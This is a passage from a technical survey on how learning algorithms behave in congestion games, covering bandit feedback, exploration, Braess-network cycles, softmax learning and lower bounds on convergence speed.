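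Fleet operators avoid this problem because they can split their traffic between routes instead of choosing one route at random. Suppose each player has one unit of traffic to split. Putting more of its own traffic on A slows that traffic down, so the potential rises in every direction away from the even split, which is the only equilibrium. Bravo and colleagues prove that bandit learners using a suitable rule converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 in monotone games like this one.

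### Strict equilibria attract, mixed ones do not

The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, as restated in *Strategic stability under regularized learning*, is that in every finite game, a state is stable and attracting under the replicator equation if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, prove the same equivalence for a family of learning algorithms, including exponential weights, that run in rounds with noisy feedback. Here, stable and attracting means that for any probability below 1, players who start close enough to the equilibrium stay near it and converge to it with at least that probability. Certainty is impossible because one unlucky estimate can move a player far from the equilibrium.

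Giannou and colleagues find that the same equilibria are stable under full and bandit feedback, as long as bandit learners use suitable schedules. With step sizes $n^{-p}$ and exploration rates $n^{-q}$, the result requires $p+q>1$ and $2p-q>1$. The first condition is needed because opponents also explore, so a player measures its costs against slightly distorted strategies. The resulting errors, weighted by the step sizes, must have a finite sum. The second condition keeps the total noise finite.

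For exponential weights in the two-route game, the stability half of the proof fits in a paragraph. Let $L_n$ be player 1's log-odds of taking A in round $n$, and suppose player 2 takes B at least three quarters of the time. Then A is cheaper for player 1 by at least 0.25 on average, so

$$L_n\ \ge\ L_0+\tfrac14\sum_{k<n}\eta_k+\text{(accumulated noise)}.$$

By Doob's inequality, a sum of errors averaging zero, with total variance $V$, has probability at most $V/M^2$ of ever moving further than $M$ from zero. With $V=0.1$ and $M=2$, this bound is 2.5 per cent for each player, so two players who start about 96 per cent committed to separate routes have at least a 95 per cent chance of both staying above 75 per cent for ever. When they do, both commit fully in the limit, because the steps sum to infinity while the accumulated noise stays bounded. Giannou and colleagues use a similar argument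 with a general energy function in place of the log-odds.

The instability half of the theorem needs even less. At a mixed equilibrium, some player gets different feedback from two of the actions it uses. A single round therefore shifts that player's log-odds by an amount proportional to the step size, which carries play out of any small enough neighbourhood. This holds for every step size, but the instability is weak, since a learner with a tiny step size leaves only a tiny neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't rule out that play leaves and later converges to the mixed equilibrium.

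Heliou and colleagues provide stronger evidence against that. They remark that when learners see noisy costs for all actions, the limit is pure with probability 1 if the noise pushes in every direction. This condition seems to hold for bandit learners at 50–50, where all four combinations of routes occur and move the two players' log-odds in different directions. Convergence to a pure equilibrium in the two-route game is therefore a well-founded inference from the theorems, though the bandit theorem itself guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

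### Fixed steps and sampled actions

*Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* studies players who use exponential weights with fixed steps instead of shrinking ones. Step sizes may differ between players. After each round, players see what each of their actions would have cost given the others' choices. Play is then a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one.

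The main result is that, for any strict equilibrium, with probability 1, either the players choose it in every round from some point on, or the probability that they choose it tends to zero. This is because, under full feedback, each time a strict equilibrium occurs, every player sees that its own action was the best one and shifts further towards it. So from any starting point that gives the equilibrium a positive probability, there is a positive chance that the players never choose anything else. If they keep returning to states where that chance is not small, they eventually play the equilibrium in every round from then on. The total probability of playing some strict equilibrium likewise tends to 0 or 1.

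One of the paper's examples is the two-route game with player 2's routes relabelled. The paper proves that play in this game always settles on a split. If the probability of each split tended to zero, play would have to approach a shared route and stay there. But near (A,A), each player keeps seeing the other on A, so B gains weight until they leave (A,A).

The split that emerges depends partly on luck and partly on the players' starting probabilities. In simulations of 500 runs from each starting point, players who started at 50–50 ended in one particular split in 49 per cent of runs. That share fell to 18 per cent when each player started with a probability of 0.4 of choosing its part of that split, and to 1 per cent when the probability was 0.3.

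Bandit feedback also rules out many mixed equilibria as limits of play. The paper proves that if play converges, the limit must be an equilibrium in which all the actions a player uses cost the same as one another for every choice the others might make, and not just on average. The equilibrium in which both players flip fair coins fails this test, because A costs 1 or 0.5 depending on the other player's choice. The third player in the earlier example passes, because both routes cost 1 as long as the first two stay apart. Under full feedback with fixed steps, its probabilities stop changing. A bandit learner in its place would keep adding $1/p$ to whichever route it had just taken, so its probabilities would never settle.

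Beyond such examples, it is not known whether play converges in general. With fixed steps, the expected potential can rise on average from one round to the next, so it is no longer a reliable measure of progress. The paper finds states in the two-route game where this happens even for very small steps, when one player's step is much smaller than the other's. It proves convergence for games in which players gain only by all choosing the same action, and leaves open whether play always converges in games where all players receive the same payoff. That question matters for congestion games because, under full feedback, exponential weights behave in them exactly as if every player's cost were the potential. In any potential game, a player's cost is the potential plus a term that its own action doesn't affect, and under full feedback this term cancels out of the weights.

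The paper also leaves the bandit case for future work. The term that cancels under full feedback doesn't cancel when a learner divides its own cost by $p(a)$, so the equivalence no longer holds. The sawtooth argument resolves one version of the bandit case by showing that plain EXP3 with costs and a fixed step can't settle in the two-route game.

### Noise that never fades

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, study the opposite idealisation, in which time is continuous, so players cannot overshoot, but random shocks never stop hitting their running totals. They prove that in any finite game, at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. They also prove that play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, and that an equilibrium is stable and attracting if and only if it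 is strict. Under such noise, play therefore never settles in a game without a pure equilibrium. Congestion games always have a pure equilibrium, but this alone doesn't guarantee that play will converge to one.

Noise tends to push a learner towards extremes. If a driver is choosing between two roads of equal average cost, and noise moves the driver's log-odds by about 0.1 a round, the log-odds will typically be about 10 from their starting point after 10,000 rounds. At that time there is a 77 per cent chance that the driver has a more than 95 per cent probability of choosing one of the roads. This commitment isn't permanent, because a random walk of this kind always eventually returns close to its starting point.

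The effect of noise depends on how it enters the learning rule. Cauvin and colleagues contrast their model with an older one in which people imitate others who seem to be doing better, with random errors. If the noise in that model is strong enough, every pure profile becomes stable, including those in the two-route game where both players share a road. Cauvin and colleagues also identify a gap in Boone and Mertikopoulos's earlier proof of a related stability result for learning in rounds.

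Their theorems do not directly cover EXP3. They assume that the strength of the noise stays bounded, but the variance of an importance-weighted estimate grows without limit as the action's probability $p(a)$ approaches zero. Giving every action a fixed minimum probability would restore the bound, but it would also keep players away from pure strategies.

### When noise breaks the lockstep

Identical players stay identical if they receive identical information. If both drivers hear the same traffic report, their probabilities move together, however inaccurate the report is. Their probabilities diverge only if the noise differs between them. Cauvin and colleagues allow the delays on overlapping routes to be correlated, but require some noise in every direction, which excludes a shock that affects all players equally.

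In a large population, the result depends on the feedback. Suppose $N$ drivers choose between two routes, each with a cost equal to half its load, and all start near 50–50. Let $a=\eta N$, as in the previous section. The results below are calculated from the update rules and are not published theorems.

Under full feedback, the drivers' random draws shift the load on A by about $\sqrt N/2$ from its expected value. This shift moves everyone's log-odds in the same direction by about $a/(2\sqrt N)$, which vanishes as $N$ grows. Two drivers who took different routes see cost differences that are 1 apart, so their log-odds separate by only $\eta$. With 1,000 drivers and $a=8$, sorting takes roughly 1,500 rounds or more, and until then the population map from the previous section should describe the traffic well.

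Under bandit feedback, each driver divides the cost of the route taken, about $N/4$, by the probability of choosing it, about one half. The log-odds of choosing A then fall by about $a/2$ for drivers who took A and rise by the same amount for those who took B, however large the population is. The drivers therefore stop moving in lockstep after a single round. With $a=12$, a driver who was equally likely to take either route today and took A has only a 0.25 per cent chance of taking it tomorrow.

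The total traffic, meanwhile, may stay calm. About half the drivers took A and leave it, the other half took B and leave that, and the two groups swap places. For a very large population, if today's share on A is off by a small amount $\delta$, tomorrow's expected share is off by $\delta$ times

$$\frac{1}{\cosh^2(a/4)}-\tanh(a/4).$$

This factor lies between −1 and 1 for every positive $a$, so the error shrinks. With $a=12$ it is about −0.985, whereas for drivers who knew both expected costs the factor would be −2. For small $a$ the two factors agree. The calculation covers only one round from a common starting point; later rounds are harder to calculate because the drivers differ. Still, it shows that the chaos theorems for large populations, which assume that every driver knows both expected costs, don't apply to bandit learners at large steps.

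## Exploration: trying other resources while others do the same

A bandit learner must occasionally take a route that looks worse than its favourite. In a congestion game, this adds to the load on that route, so everyone already there measures a longer delay, whereas a gambler who explores leaves the slot machines unchanged. Young writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that "the act of learning changes the object to be learned".

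Suppose two players have settled on separate routes in the two-route game, and each explores at a rate of 0.1, which puts it on the other's route in one round out of twenty. Each player loses 0.0225 per round through its own exploration (see the previous section) and another 0.025 through the other player's. Exploration also produces misleading data. About once in 400 rounds the players swap routes, and each observes a cost of 0.5 on a route that would have cost 1 if the other player had stayed.

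In larger groups, learners often test a resource while others are exploring too. If 100 learners each explore at a rate of 0.01, at least one of them picks at random in 63 per cent of rounds. Carissimo (2024) found in *Counter-Intuitive Effects of Q-Learning Exploration in a Congestion Dilemma* that simultaneous exploration can leave the whole group better off than at equilibrium.

### Decaying, constant and softmax exploration

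If the exploration rate decays to zero, play can settle permanently, but a learner whose rate falls too fast stops learning. With a rate of $1/t^2$ in round $t$, it makes fewer than two random picks on average however long it plays, and it may never retry a route that happened to be crowded on those occasions. A rate of $1/\sqrt t$ gives about 2,000 random picks in a million rounds. The convergence theorem of Heliou and colleagues therefore ties the decay of exploration to the decay of the step size.

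A constant rate keeps a learner adaptable, but the learner also goes on disturbing everyone else after play has settled.

Neither schedule depends on how bad an action looks. Softmax exploration does, because it chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-Q(a)/\tau}$, where $Q(a)$ is the estimated cost and $\tau$ is the temperature. With two routes and $\tau=0.1$, a learner picks the route with the higher estimated cost 38 per cent of the time if the difference is 0.05, and 0.7 per cent of the time if it is 0.5. An epsilon-greedy learner with a rate of 0.1 picks it 5 per cent of the time in both cases.

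Exponential weights uses the same formula with the sum of all past costs in place of $Q$. These sums keep growing, so exponential weights can put almost all its probability on one route. A softmax learner uses a moving average instead, so at a fixed temperature it never stops randomising.

### Q-learners on the Braess network

Carissimo and colleagues put epsilon-greedy learners on a road network that Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Drivers choose among three routes. "Up" takes a congestible road, then one with a fixed cost of 1. "Down" takes a different fixed-cost road, then another congestible road. "Cross" takes both congestible roads, which a free link connects. The cost of a congestible road to each user is the share of all drivers who are on it. If shares $u$, $d$ and $c$ of the drivers take up, down and cross, the route costs are as follows.

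| Route | Cost | If everyone takes cross | If half take up and half take down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | $1+u+c$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Down | $1+d+c$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cross | $1+c$ | 2 | 1 |

Cross is faster than up by $u$ and faster than down by $d$, whatever the other drivers do. It is never the slower choice, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and each trip takes 2. Without the free link, the drivers would split between up and down, and each trip would take 1.5. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes every driver's trip longer.

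Two features of the network matter for learning. When everyone is on cross, a driver who leaves alone still pays 2, so the equilibrium is not strict, and the results about strict equilibria in the previous section say nothing about it. The equilibrium is also the worst outcome available. The average cost works out as

$$1+c+u^2+d^2,$$

which never exceeds 2 and is below 2 for any mixture of routes. Drivers who chose among the three at random would pay about 1.56 on average. In the two-route population of the section on step size, the equilibrium was the best outcome, and any swing away from it raised the cost. Here any swing lowers it.

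Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 learners for 100,000 rounds with a constant exploration rate of 0.01, and repeated each setting 40 times. In the basic version, where the learners had bandit feedback, their average cost moved in asymmetric cycles, dropping suddenly from near the equilibrium level towards the optimum and then rising slowly again. Economists call a similar pattern an Edgeworth cycle, in which two firms gradually undercut each other until one abruptly raises its price.

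The paper traces the cycles to delay. A learner updates its estimate for a route only when it takes that route, so its other estimates go stale. An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the lopsided shape. Suppose all 100 learners are on cross, which costs 2, and 60 of them remember an outer route as costing 1.9, half of them up and half down. In the same round, those 60 all see that cross now costs more than their alternative, and they switch. Now $c=0.4$ and $u=d=0.3$, so cross costs 1.4, the outer routes cost 1.7, and the average drops from 2 to 1.58.

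The 60 who left have a cost of 1.7 and estimate the cost of cross at 2, so they stay where they are. Each has a one-in-300 chance per round of trying cross at random, so about one learner every five rounds discovers its lower cost. With a step size of 0.7, a single visit at a cost of 1.41 lowers that learner's estimate from 2 to about 1.59, and it stays on cross. Each arrival adds 0.01 to the cost of cross, so its average cost rises until it again exceeds many learners' estimates for the alternatives. Learners leave suddenly because everyone on cross observes its cost every round, but they return gradually because the others discover the lower cost one at a time.

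In this example, a learner with a step size of 0.1 would need to try cross seven times before its preference changed, which would take about 2,100 rounds. That fits the simulations, where smaller step sizes produced longer cycles. Step sizes between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the lowest average cost and short, very lopsided cycles. A step size of 0.01 produced long flat stretches near the equilibrium. The paper advises against reading much into the exact 0.6 to 0.8 range, because it depends on the other settings. Learners showed the same trend whether their initial estimates favoured cross or were random.

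In other runs, the learners also updated their estimates for the routes they had not taken, using the costs other drivers had incurred there and a separate step size between zero and the ordinary one. When the two step sizes were equal, the cycles disappeared. The estimates for up and cross then average the same rounds with the same weights, and in each of those rounds up cost $u$ more than cross. Once the effect of the starting values has faded, the estimate for up can't be below the one for cross. Under bandit feedback, a learner instead compares the current cost of cross with the cost of up in some earlier round, when traffic was different.

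So more feedback took the learners to equilibrium and made all of them worse off. The overshooting described in the section on step size requires the better route to become the worse one when too many drivers take it. That can't happen on this network, even with full feedback, because Cross gets slower as it fills up but never becomes the worse choice.

### Who would choose the best step size?

If one person could set the step size for all 100 learners, about 0.6 would be a good choice. Carissimo and colleagues asked whether 100 separate designers, each trying to minimise one learner's cost, would choose it too. They gave 99 learners the same step size, varied the last one's, and compared that learner's average cost with the population's in the same run. The difference is a reasonable estimate of what the deviator gains, as long as one learner in a hundred barely affects the rest.

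In the test, no step size or exploration rate was the best choice for one learner when all the others used it too. When the others used a step size of 0.6, the remaining learner did best with about 0.01. When they used step sizes below 0.05, it did best with a large one such as 0.5. Similarly, a learner did better by exploring more when the others explored rarely, because it discovered sooner that cross was uncongested again, and by exploring less when the others explored a lot.

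The paper attributes a slow learner's advantage in a fast population to its averaging out noise. The cost table suggests a simpler explanation. A driver who always takes cross has a cost of $1+c$, which is $u^2+d^2$ less than the average driver's, or 0.18 less in the example above. A learner that averages over whole cycles should come to rank cross first and keep taking it. The cycles depend on learners who have positive regret and never correct it.

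For the same reason, the finding that no common setting is stable holds only among the learners studied. If designers could also hard-code a route, "always cross" for everyone would be stable, at a cost of 2 each. Carissimo and colleagues expect a mixture of fast and slow learners at equilibrium, with costs little or no lower than if everyone took cross. They also find that it is always in a learner's interest to use whatever it can see of other drivers' costs, although everyone is better off if nobody can see them. They suggest that a traffic authority might slow access to this information. Real commuter populations are already mixed, and the section on experiments discusses *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026), which studies learners with unequal step sizes.

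### Is it collusion?

Carissimo and colleagues call the savings "collusion", a term from the economics of pricing, where economists worry that pricing algorithms will keep prices above the competitive level without their owners agreeing to it. They usually worry about algorithms that remember past prices, because these can learn to answer a rival's price cut with one of their own, and this threat keeps prices high.

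The learners on the Braess network have no memory of what others did, so they can neither reward nor punish anyone. Carissimo and colleagues point out that the cycles arise from the learning process, not from convergence to strategies that support one another. "Collusion" therefore describes the outcome, since the players do better than at equilibrium, but is misleading about the cause, which is that they are slow to notice a faster route. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, whom Carissimo and colleagues cite, raise a similar doubt about pricing. They found that high prices disappeared when algorithms explored by playing the equilibrium price instead of a random one.

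The paper also argues that each designer would gain by deviating from the settings that produce cycles, so cycles with high average prices in real markets would be evidence that the designers colluded. This seems too quick, because it assumes that every designer has tuned the settings against the others, and many people leave software on its defaults. A hundred drivers who installed the same routing program would have the same step size without having agreed on it.

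### Steering with recommendations

Another way to lower costs is to give learners a signal. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) studies Q-learners on the same network who receive a recommendation before each choice. The learners have no built-in tendency to follow it. Each one keeps a separate set of estimated costs for every recommendation it might receive, and learns from experience how to respond to each.

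The recommender in this study knows every learner's estimates. To get a learner to choose up, it sends a signal for which that learner currently estimates up to have the lowest cost. It also considers how the next cost will change the estimates, and chooses signals that lead learners to overestimate the cost of cross. Having more signals makes it more likely that at least one will favour up. If each signal independently has a one-in-three chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 30 per cent with three signals and practically zero with 93.

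The simulations ran for 10,000 rounds with 100 to 900 learners, a step size of 0.1 and exploration that decayed to zero. With 93 signals, the learners ended very close to the optimum. With three signals chosen at random, they ended at equilibrium. Without recommendations, they ended between the two, so decaying exploration alone did not lead them to equilibrium. Once a learner stops exploring, it cannot discover that an outdated estimate is wrong.

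The recommender has to keep varying its recommendations. A learner who always receives the same one uses only one set of estimates and behaves as if there were no signal, even if other learners receive different recommendations. The paper acknowledges that no real system would know every driver's estimates, and that the method amounts to confusing the learners, which an operator with other aims could also do.

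### Softmax learners and quantal response equilibrium

The natural resting point for softmax players at a fixed temperature is a quantal response equilibrium, which came up briefly in the section on step size. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995. It is a profile in which each player's probabilities are the softmax of the expected costs that the other players' probabilities produce:

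$$x_i(a)=\frac{e^{-c_i(a)/\tau_i}}{\sum_b e^{-c_i(b)/\tau_i}}.$$

At very low temperatures these equilibria are close to Nash equilibria. At very high ones everyone picks uniformly at random.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse a continuous-time version of Q-learning with softmax. It is the replicator dynamic with an added term that pulls each player's probabilities towards uniform. They prove that in games with a potential, play converges to a set of quantal response equilibria, even if players have different temperatures. Written for costs, the proof uses the function

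$$F(x)=\Phi(x)-\sum_i\tau_i H(x_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the expected potential and $H(x_i)=-\sum_a x_i(a)\ln x_i(a)$ is the entropy of player $i$'s strategy, which is largest when the player chooses uniformly. $F$ falls along every path until play comes to rest. A learner behaves as if randomness were worth something to it, and the temperature sets the price.

In the two-route game, when the players move apart from 50–50 by a small amount $s$ each, the potential falls by $s^2$, as in the previous section. If both have temperature $\tau$, the entropy term raises $F$ by $4\tau s^2$. Above $\tau=\frac14$ this rise outweighs the fall, and the saddle at 50–50 becomes a stable minimum, so players who explore this much never sort themselves onto different routes. Below $\frac14$ they move apart, each favouring a different route. At $\tau=0.2$ each player settles at about 86 per cent on one route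 and 14 per cent on the other, and at $\tau=0.1$ at about 99 and 1 per cent.

On the Braess network, more randomness lowers the average cost. The figures below are calculated from the softmax formula and the cost table for a large population in which everyone uses the same probabilities.

| Temperature | Share on cross | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 1.74 |
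| 1 | 40% | 1.58 |
| Uniform choice | 33% | 1.56 |

These drivers do better than the Nash equilibrium without any cycles, so a result below 2 on this network is weak evidence that learners have coordinated.

Changing the temperature gradually can have sudden effects if a game has several equilibria. One of Leonardos and Piliouras's examples is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters who both go for a stag get 3 each, and two who go for hares get 1.5 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2. The game has a potential, so by Monderer and Shapley's theorem it is equivalent to some congestion game. If both hunters start with the stag and the temperature rises slowly, the softmax formula implies that the probability of hunting the stag falls from 100 to about 82 per cent as $\tau$ reaches 0.363. Above that temperature, this resting point no longer exists, and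 play jumps to one where the probability is about 2 per cent. When the temperature goes back to zero, the hunters stay with hares, at half the original payoff.

Exploration favours hunting hares, the safer choice against an unpredictable partner. In games where the safer equilibrium is also the better one, a period of high temperature helps. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the gain or loss from exploration can be arbitrarily large, even in games with two players and two actions. In a simulated potential game with ten actions per player, they started play near each of the 100 pure profiles. Without exploration, the runs settled at different local optima. After the temperature had risen and fallen, they all ended at the same one, which happened to be the best. When the two players preferred different equilibria, the result depended on when and how much each explored.

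The theorem assumes continuous time and players who know the expected payoff of every action, which removes the overshooting and noise described in the previous two sections. In games without a potential, convergence is not assured, a point that *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras) stresses for games with more than two players. Exploration can help there too. *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan) shows that exploration brings smooth Q-learning close to an equilibrium in any network game, where players interact with their neighbours on a graph.

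### Experimenting rarely and keeping what works

The stale estimates on the Braess network arise because players remember a cost for every route. A player could instead remember only its current route and what that route cost last time. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) studies a rule of this kind, called simple experimentation. Each player has a baseline route and a baseline cost.

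1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, take the baseline route. Otherwise pick a route at random.
2. After trying a different route, adopt it as the new baseline if it cost less than the baseline cost. If it did not, change nothing.
3. After taking the baseline route, replace the baseline cost with the cost just paid.

The rule provably works in every weakly acyclic game, meaning a game in which some sequence of improving moves, by one player at a time, leads from any profile to a pure Nash equilibrium. Rosenthal's potential guarantees that congestion games are weakly acyclic. For any probability $p$ below 1, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the players are at a pure Nash equilibrium with probability at least $p$ in every sufficiently late round.

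Marden and colleagues tested the rule on the Braess network with 1,000 drivers and $\varepsilon=0.0025$. Over 10,000 rounds, almost all the drivers moved to cross, and the total cost approached the equilibrium value of 2,000. These drivers had the same bandit feedback as the cycling Q-learners, but a driver who tries cross compares the cost of cross with what the old route cost a round or so earlier. Cross is cheaper than the outer routes in every round, so the driver usually finds that it costs less.

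Equilibrium is not a good outcome on this network, so tolls were added in the simulation. A road with $k$ users and cost $c(k)$ charges each of them $(k-1)[c(k)-c(k-1)]$, the delay that one more user causes the others. The cost plus toll for the $k$th arrival is then $k\,c(k)-(k-1)\,c(k-1)$. Summed over all arrivals, this gives $k\,c(k)$, the total cost on the road, so the potential of the game with tolls is the total travel cost. That total fell to about 1,500 in the simulation. The tolls make the optimum an equilibrium in any congestion game, but worse equilibria may also exist.

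If players' costs are noisy, one lucky measurement can make a player leave a good route. The paper therefore proposes long phases in which each player keeps the same baseline route, samples all its routes and switches only if another was better on average by a stated margin. In a simulation with phases of 500,000 rounds, play favoured cross. However, the simulation's exploration rate and margin lie outside the range that the theorem covers, so it shows only how the rule behaved in one case. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part B* (Chasparis, 2025) analyses another payoff-based rule for weakly acyclic games with noise.

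Rules like simple experimentation can fail in games that have a pure equilibrium but no improving path to it. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) handles these games by giving each player one of four moods. A content player experiments rarely, as above. If its payoff changes when it hasn't experimented, another player must have moved, and it becomes hopeful after a rise or watchful after a drop, for one round. A watchful player whose payoff stays down becomes discontent and picks actions at random until it becomes content again by chance. Discontent can spread to every player, and the players can then jump together to any equilibrium.

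Young proves that the process plays a pure equilibrium nearly all the time in any game that has one, provided that every group of players can affect somebody outside it. The result holds for two-player games even without this condition. Congestion games always have improving paths, so learners don't need the moods there. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) designed a rule that leads players to an efficient outcome rather than an equilibrium, again without communication and with each player responding only to its own payoffs.

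### Stochastic stability

A rule that never stops experimenting can guarantee at most that players are at an equilibrium nearly all the time, because an unlucky combination of experiments will sooner or later move them away from it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's notion of stochastic stability helps describe how much of the time they spend there. For a fixed exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the players' baselines form a Markov chain, which in the long run spends a certain share of its time in each state. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

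One finds these states by counting experiments. If moving from one state to another takes $k$ experiments, the probability of the move is proportional to $\varepsilon^k$, so for small $\varepsilon$ it depends mainly on $k$. In the proofs for both simple experimentation and the four-mood rule, a single well-chosen experiment can make progress from a state that isn't an equilibrium, while leaving an equilibrium takes at least two in close succession. The chain therefore leaves equilibria much more rarely than it leaves other states.

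In the two-route game under simple experimentation, it takes three experiments to leave an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 is on A and player 2 is on B. Player 1 first tries B, incurs a cost of 1, and goes back to A. Player 2 also incurs a cost of 1 in that round, and this becomes its baseline. If both players happen to experiment in the next round, they swap routes and each incurs a cost of 0.5. Player 1 sees no improvement and returns to A. Player 2's cost is below its baseline, so it adopts A, and both players are now on A.

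With an exploration rate of 0.01, each player leaves its baseline route in 0.5 per cent of rounds, and this sequence occurs about once in four million rounds. When both baselines are the same route, one player's experiment separates them, which takes about 100 rounds. So the baselines are at equilibrium more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Actual play is at equilibrium in about 99 per cent of rounds, because experiments put both players on the same route in the other 1 per cent.

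With more players, the exploration rate has to be much lower. Among the 1,000 simulated drivers, an average of 2.5 picked at random in each round, and only 8 per cent of rounds had no random picks. For 99 per cent of rounds to have no experiments, each driver could experiment only once in about 100,000 rounds, which is once in 270 years for someone who drives to work every day.

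## Speed: how many rounds equilibrium takes

Heliou and colleagues proved that bandit learners with suitable schedules reach a Nash equilibrium with probability 1, but their theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. A commuter who drives to work for forty years plays about 10,000 rounds, so a guarantee that takes effect after a million rounds would come too late. A router that plays a thousand rounds a second would reach that point within 17 minutes.

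### Old costs as a debt

A rule that provably converges can be extremely slow even in a small game. In the game below, both players always incur the same cost.

| | Player 2 on A | Player 2 on B | Player 2 on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 on A | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Player 1 on B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 on C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The shared cost is a potential, so the game is equivalent to some congestion game. Both players start on A. If they took turns to improve, player 2 would move to B, then player 1 to B, player 2 to C and player 1 to C. These four moves would bring them to the only pure equilibrium, where the cost is 0. Only one player has a reason to move at each stage, so letting both move at once would not change the sequence.

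Fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, converges in every potential game. Each player adds up what each of its actions would have cost in all past rounds and takes the one with the lowest total, keeping its current action in a tie. In this game the players have a cost of 4 for one round, 3 for two rounds, 2 for seven and 1 for 28, and they reach the equilibrium in round 39. During those 28 rounds player 1 would save 1 per round by moving to C. But player 2 had played B in the previous nine rounds, when C would have cost player 1 three more per round than B (5 instead of 2). C's total therefore starts 27 higher than B's and takes 28 rounds to fall below it.

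Each new stage has to make up a deficit that built up during the earlier stages, so the lengths multiply. In a longer staircase of the same kind, the players need 1,025 rounds to reach equilibrium if they have four actions each, 54,332 if they have five and 4.7 million if they have six. At one round a day, 4.7 million rounds would take about 13,000 years.

The staircase is a simplified version of a construction in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023). Anagnostides and colleagues extended the result to a large family of rules known as follow the regularised leader. With $c_i^\tau$ for the costs of player $i$'s actions in round $\tau$, the player's next strategy is

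$$x_i^{t+1}=\arg\min_x\Big\{\sum_{\tau\le t}\langle x,c_i^\tau\rangle+\frac{1}{\eta_t}R(x)\Big\}.$$

The regulariser $R$ penalises concentrating on few actions. If $R$ is the negative entropy, the rule is exponential weights, and as the step size $\eta_t$ goes to infinity the rule becomes fictitious play.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that two players with $K$ actions each can need $2^{\Omega(K\log K)}$ rounds to get close to an equilibrium, so the worst case grows faster than exponentially in $K$. This holds for every regulariser that treats all actions alike, whether the step size is constant or shrinks as $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1.

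The hard part of the proof is showing that the players don't skip stages, which they might do because these rules randomise and put a little probability on later actions. A player needs a time of order $t^{\alpha}$ to shift from one action to the next, while the other player's debts take a time of order $t$ to work off, so each shift is complete before the other player reacts. Small steps ensure that the potential never rises, but they don't prevent slow convergence.

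In these theorems, players learn the expected cost of every action. EXP3 adds up cost estimates that are correct on average, so on average it accumulates the same costs. The lower bound doesn't formally cover EXP3, but having less information is unlikely to make it converge faster.

The memory that creates the debts also makes exponential weights fast near a strict equilibrium. There, each player's other actions cost at least some fixed amount more than the equilibrium action, so their odds shrink by a constant factor each round. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves nearly exponential convergence for a version of exponential weights if the players see the cost of every action and start close to a strict equilibrium.

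With more players, fictitious play can be slower still. If $n$ players have two actions each, the joint choices are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and a lone deviation moves play along an edge. Anagnostides and colleagues use a result from coding theory that a path along the edges can visit a fixed fraction of all $2^n$ corners without ever passing next to an earlier part of itself. If the cost falls by one unit at each corner of such a path, the players must follow the whole path, spending at least $(k-1)!$ rounds at the $k$-th corner. At the twentieth corner that is more than $10^{17}$ rounds. The whole path takes at least $(C\cdot2^n)!$ rounds for some constant $C$, which is doubly exponential in the number of players. But this construction uses an enormous range of costs. If the costs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound applies only to getting within about $1/2^n$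 of equilibrium, whereas the two-player result already applies at moderate accuracy.

If players take turns, use any rule with vanishing regret, and change strategy only when this saves at least $\varepsilon$ against the others' current play, they come within $2\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in at most $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$ rounds. Each change lowers the potential by at least $\varepsilon$, so the number of changes is bounded. Between changes all strategies stay fixed, so a rule with vanishing regret must eventually propose the better action, but the wait can be several times as long as all the play before it.

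These are all worst cases. Regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to the regret accumulated for that action, can also take exponential time on a version of the same construction. But *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) cites benchmark results in which rules of this kind clearly beat gradient descent.

### Why gradient steps avoid the debt

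In projected gradient descent, each player subtracts the latest costs, times the step size, from its probabilities, and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\Pi\big[x_i^t-\eta\,c_i^t\big].$$

The projection $\Pi$ sets negative numbers to zero, so an action that has been bad for a thousand rounds has probability zero, just like one that has been bad for ten. Its probability starts rising in the first round in which it is the best action. In the six-action staircase with a step size of 0.04, a saving of 1 shifts 0.02 of a player's probability per round, so each of the ten moves takes about 50 rounds. Play reaches the equilibrium after roughly 500 rounds instead of 4.7 million.

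Follow-the-regularised-leader with $R(x)=\frac12\|x\|^2$ adds up all past costs and then projects. Gradient descent projects after every round, so it discards the excess cost an action accumulates after its probability reaches zero. The lower bound covers follow-the-regularised-leader but not gradient descent.

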